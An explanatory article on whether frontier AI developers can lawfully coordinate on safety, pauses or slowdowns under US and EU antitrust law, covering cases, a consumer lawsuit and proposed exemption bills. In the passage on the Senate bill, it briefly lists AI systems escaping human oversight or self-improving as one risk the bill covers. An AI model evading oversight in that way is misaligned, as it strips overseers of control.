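A safety argument may not make an agreement lawful even under the rule of reason, as Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers couldn't justify their ban by saying that competition was dangerous. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make much the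 same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from any developer.

Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to limits on output when a product couldn't exist without some agreement between rivals. In 1984, the Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football because teams can't play a season without agreeing on rules. The Court still struck the limits down. Developers can build AI systems without any agreement between them, so this exception probably wouldn't help them.

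Courts usually judge exchanges of information by their effects too. In 1969, the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that told each other, on request, what they had last charged particular customers. They hadn't agreed on a price, but the exchange had kept prices from falling. In a 2001 case about oil companies that shared salary data, an appeals court considered how concentrated the market was and whether the information was current, specific to one company and not public. If two of the handful of frontier developers held a private call about next month's release, all of these factors would count against them.

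### Four agreements that developers might make

Courts have little experience with agreements between AI developers, so the second column below is a prediction.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| One developer tells another about a vulnerability | Rule of reason, and rarely a problem | Agreeing to cut off the same customers |
| Two developers test each other's models | Rule of reason | Revealing unreleased capabilities or release dates |
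| Several developers agree not to release models that fail a common test | Rule of reason if it works like a safety standard, per se if it works like a limit on output | Choosing a test that mainly keeps out smaller rivals |
| Several developers agree to slow down | Possibly illegal per se | Monitoring and penalties, which help prove that there is an agreement |

Sharing a vulnerability is the easiest case, because the developer that receives the warning can still do what it likes, but lawyers can make companies cautious even about this. Chinese labs have been training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation, and each American developer sees only some of the suspicious accounts. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had made its members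 cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and they hadn't discussed how to counter it. If they agreed to ban the same accounts, a customer could call the agreement a boycott.

Competitors that test models jointly produce something that neither could produce as well alone, which counts in their favour under the rule of reason. The results are more sensitive when the models are unreleased. An outside body could run the tests and tell each developer only about its own model. Each developer would then decide for itself whether to release.

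A common release threshold is harder to classify. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, which pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. It is higher if each signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, because one developer's failed test then stops another developer's work. It is highest if the developers make a direct agreement with each other.

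An agreed slowdown most resembles a classic limit on output, and the measures that would make it last also make it easier to challenge in court. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, checks and penalties all help prove that an agreement exists. The sugar refiners discussed earlier had this problem in 1936, when the Supreme Court found the unlawful restraint in the steps they took to make everyone stick to announced prices, not in the announcements themselves.

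### How carmakers' technical meetings became a cartel

In the European Commission's car-emissions case, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had good reasons to meet. They met regularly to discuss a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. More fluid cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

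The Commission found that, between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers used these meetings to coordinate the sizes of their AdBlue tanks, the distance a car could travel between refills and their estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Each could then be confident that the others wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In July 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development, which European competition law explicitly prohibits rivals from agreeing to do.

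The carmakers could harm outsiders without discussing prices. Suppose two of them each earn 4 when both clean only to the legal minimum. Cleaning beyond the minimum costs 1, and a carmaker that does it alone takes customers worth 2 from its rival.

| | B does the minimum | B cleans more |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the minimum** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **A cleans more** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Each carmaker earns more by cleaning more than the minimum, whatever the other does, so without a pact both would do it and earn 3 each. A pact to stick to the minimum raises their earnings to 4 each and leaves everyone else with dirtier air. Competition makes the product safer here, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. Talks between AI developers could do similar harm wherever customers reward safer systems.

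The Commission objected to only some of the cooperation. It told the companies they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, set quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop dosing software. These projects left each carmaker free to clean its exhaust as much as it wanted, whereas coordination on tank sizes removed the pressure to do so.

AI developers could use the same distinction. An agreement that nobody will release a model without ten specified tests still lets a developer run twenty. Agreeing that ten tests are enough would prevent that, and so would a meeting at which each developer learns that no rival plans to run an eleventh. The first kind of agreement can lead to the second without a change of subject, because the same experts discuss the same tests. It would help to have an outsider read the minutes and to bar developers from telling each other how far they plan to exceed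 the standard.

The US Justice Department brought a similar case in 1969, accusing the country's main carmakers of delaying pollution-control equipment through an agreement to share patents on it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

### What protection developers already have

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers the most formal protection. It requires courts to judge joint research, testing and production under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government of their venture pay only actual damages if they lose, rather than triple damages. If a developer estimates a 2 percent chance of losing a lawsuit over a joint project that caused $1 billion in losses, its expected damages are $60 million without notification and $20 million with it.

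The Act has large gaps. Companies must notify the government within 90 days of signing a written agreement, so a researcher who calls a counterpart about an urgent danger isn't covered. The Act protects organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them. An agreement only to slow development is hard to describe as joint research. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore says the Act provides only partial protection and recommends that companies involve the government.

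Federal officials issued the 2014 statement on cybersecurity because lawyers had been advising companies not to share threat information with competitors. The statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state officials, though according to Mondaq, courts may find such guidance persuasive.

Congress went further than the statement in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under that law, companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. It wasn't written for other dangers from AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. It was due to lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extended it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

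Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask it to state, in a *business review letter*, whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This often takes months, according to Just Security, but officials can speed it up. During the pandemic in 2020, they promised to answer requests about urgent medical projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Private plaintiffs can still sue even if the department does not intend to challenge the plan.

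Until December 2024, developers could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had published in 2000. Under the guidelines, officials would normally not challenge a joint research project if at least three comparable, independent efforts were competing with it. A joint safety project by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might have qualified, with Meta and xAI among the competing efforts. The guidelines would not have protected a slowdown that a court considered illegal per se. The agencies withdrew them without a replacement, and in 2026 asked the public what new guidelines should contain.

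### The dispute over a waiver

By June 2026, Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and could prove it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps for pacing AI development. The first would place outside evaluators, such as METR, inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. The news agency ANI described the other two as industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

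A company can admit evaluators without making any agreement with a rival, and Anthropic committed to doing so on its own. Coordinating with rivals on the pace of development is legally much harder. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company didn't intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already under way.

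Amodei and Altman may have been referring to different conversations. Companies probably don't need a waiver to discuss testing methods or attacks on models, but they might need one to discuss how fast to develop the next model. Whether the three companies needed a waiver therefore depends on what they discussed, which their public statements don't make clear.

Officials were mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use the two to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust head, thought existing law could accommodate safety coordination and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who held that job under the previous administration, argued that the law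 doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work.

By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for more than a narrow waiver for certain conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes the request as a broad exemption that would let the companies pursue a coordinated slowdown.

The lawsuit mentioned at the start, *Buist v. Anthropic*, shows how public talk about a waiver can become evidence. Four consumers filed it in a federal court in California on 18 September, asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. Their complaint, which contains no leaked documents, treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as an acceptance and Lehane's statement as confirmation. It also presents the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew their conduct was risky.

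The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. But they need facts that suggest an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough on its own. Endorsing a rival's essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than promising to slow down by a set amount. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost, which means estimating how much better their AI subscriptions would have been without the alleged slowdown.

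### What the Senate bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July, before Amodei's essay. Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes it as a narrow safe harbour for sharing threat information and coordinating defensive measures. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI, if their sole purpose is to reduce certain risks.

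Those risks include theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human oversight or improve themselves in ways that make such outcomes likely. A slowdown meant to protect jobs wouldn't qualify.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which the Republican Bob Latta offered to the annual defence bill a month earlier, is similar but stricter in several ways.

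| | House amendment, June | Senate bill, July |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about a slowdown | Exchange information and assistance to coordinate their strategies | Coordinate and make agreements |
| Whom they must notify first | The Justice Department and the FTC | The Justice Department |
| When the exemption fails to stop an injunction | Either agency finds bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive acts | The companies can't prove their defence, or the Attorney General shows that their plan would probably increase AI risk overall |

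The Senate bill wouldn't require companies to get the Justice Department's approval for a slowdown, or to wait after notifying the department. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so customers and smaller developers might not know about an agreement, even though they would be the most likely to notice if it served the companies better than the public.

The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists price-fixing, boycotts, market allocation and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal, but the clause in the bill that rules these out applies to information sharing, not to agreed delays. A cartel with no safety purpose would still fail the exclusive-purpose test. But a real safety pact could also work as a boycott if, say, its members refused to supply companies that hadn't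 joined.

Yet the bill might give honest developers less certainty than they want. They would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A developer that paced itself because an accident would ruin its profits, like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, might struggle to prove this even if its pact made the public safer. It could also take years for a court to accept the defence. And an American exemption wouldn't stop the European Commission from bringing another case like the one against the carmakers.

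### Where the bill and new guidance stand

The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, and the legislation tracker PolicyRisk listed no roll-call votes on it at the end of August. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had separately secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year.

The House has passed its version of the defence bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July. In late November, lawmakers still hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Supporters of the exemption will probably have to start again if it isn't in the bill, because bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

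In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most rejected a formal exemption, and many were still asking for guidance, including prompt replies to companies that request business review letters.

### For and against an exemption

An exemption would help most with agreements to slow AI development. If *Professional Engineers* bars safety as a justification, the Justice Department can issue guidance promising not to sue, but a consumer or a state could still sue and win. Just Security, whose authors gave the bill's sponsors input, adds that case-by-case legal review is too slow for urgent risks and especially hard on small companies.

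An antitrust exemption could also make developers' promises to slow down more credible. A court is unlikely to enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law. With an exemption, developers could sue a rival that broke its promise, so the pact would no longer depend entirely on non-binding talk and retaliation.

One argument against an antitrust exemption is that AI developers can already cooperate on safety without one. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and their talks with Google DeepMind began without one. Antitrust law may prevent further cooperation, but the evidence for this comes largely from the companies and their industry body, and companies also have commercial reasons to keep information from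 competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a ruse.

Companies have also used safety rules against competitors. In 1980, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association to keep plastic tubing out of its code. A jury found the largest of them liable under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in 1988. A release threshold written by the leading AI developers could exclude smaller ones in the same way. PYMNTS reports that smaller technology companies have raised that concern about Amodei's waiver.

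One of the Chamber's experts also objects to asking competition officials to weigh a loss of competition against a gain in safety. The expert argues that these officials have no special knowledge of AI risk, and that if safety can justify a restraint on competition, companies will claim that other social goals can too.

These objections apply much more strongly to protecting slowdowns than to protecting warnings. A developer that receives a warning can still compete freely, so a mistaken exemption for warnings would do the public little harm, but one for slowdowns could give customers worse products and protect the leading developers from competition without making anyone safer. The Senate bill would be easier to defend if it treated the two separately and required agreed slowdowns to be public, to expire after a fixed period and to be approved by a body that can judge the technical risk.

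Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. As Felstead points out, companies that obey such a law aren't conspiring with each other. Developers would still want to influence the threshold, but they would have to make their case to lawmakers, and smaller competitors and the public could respond.
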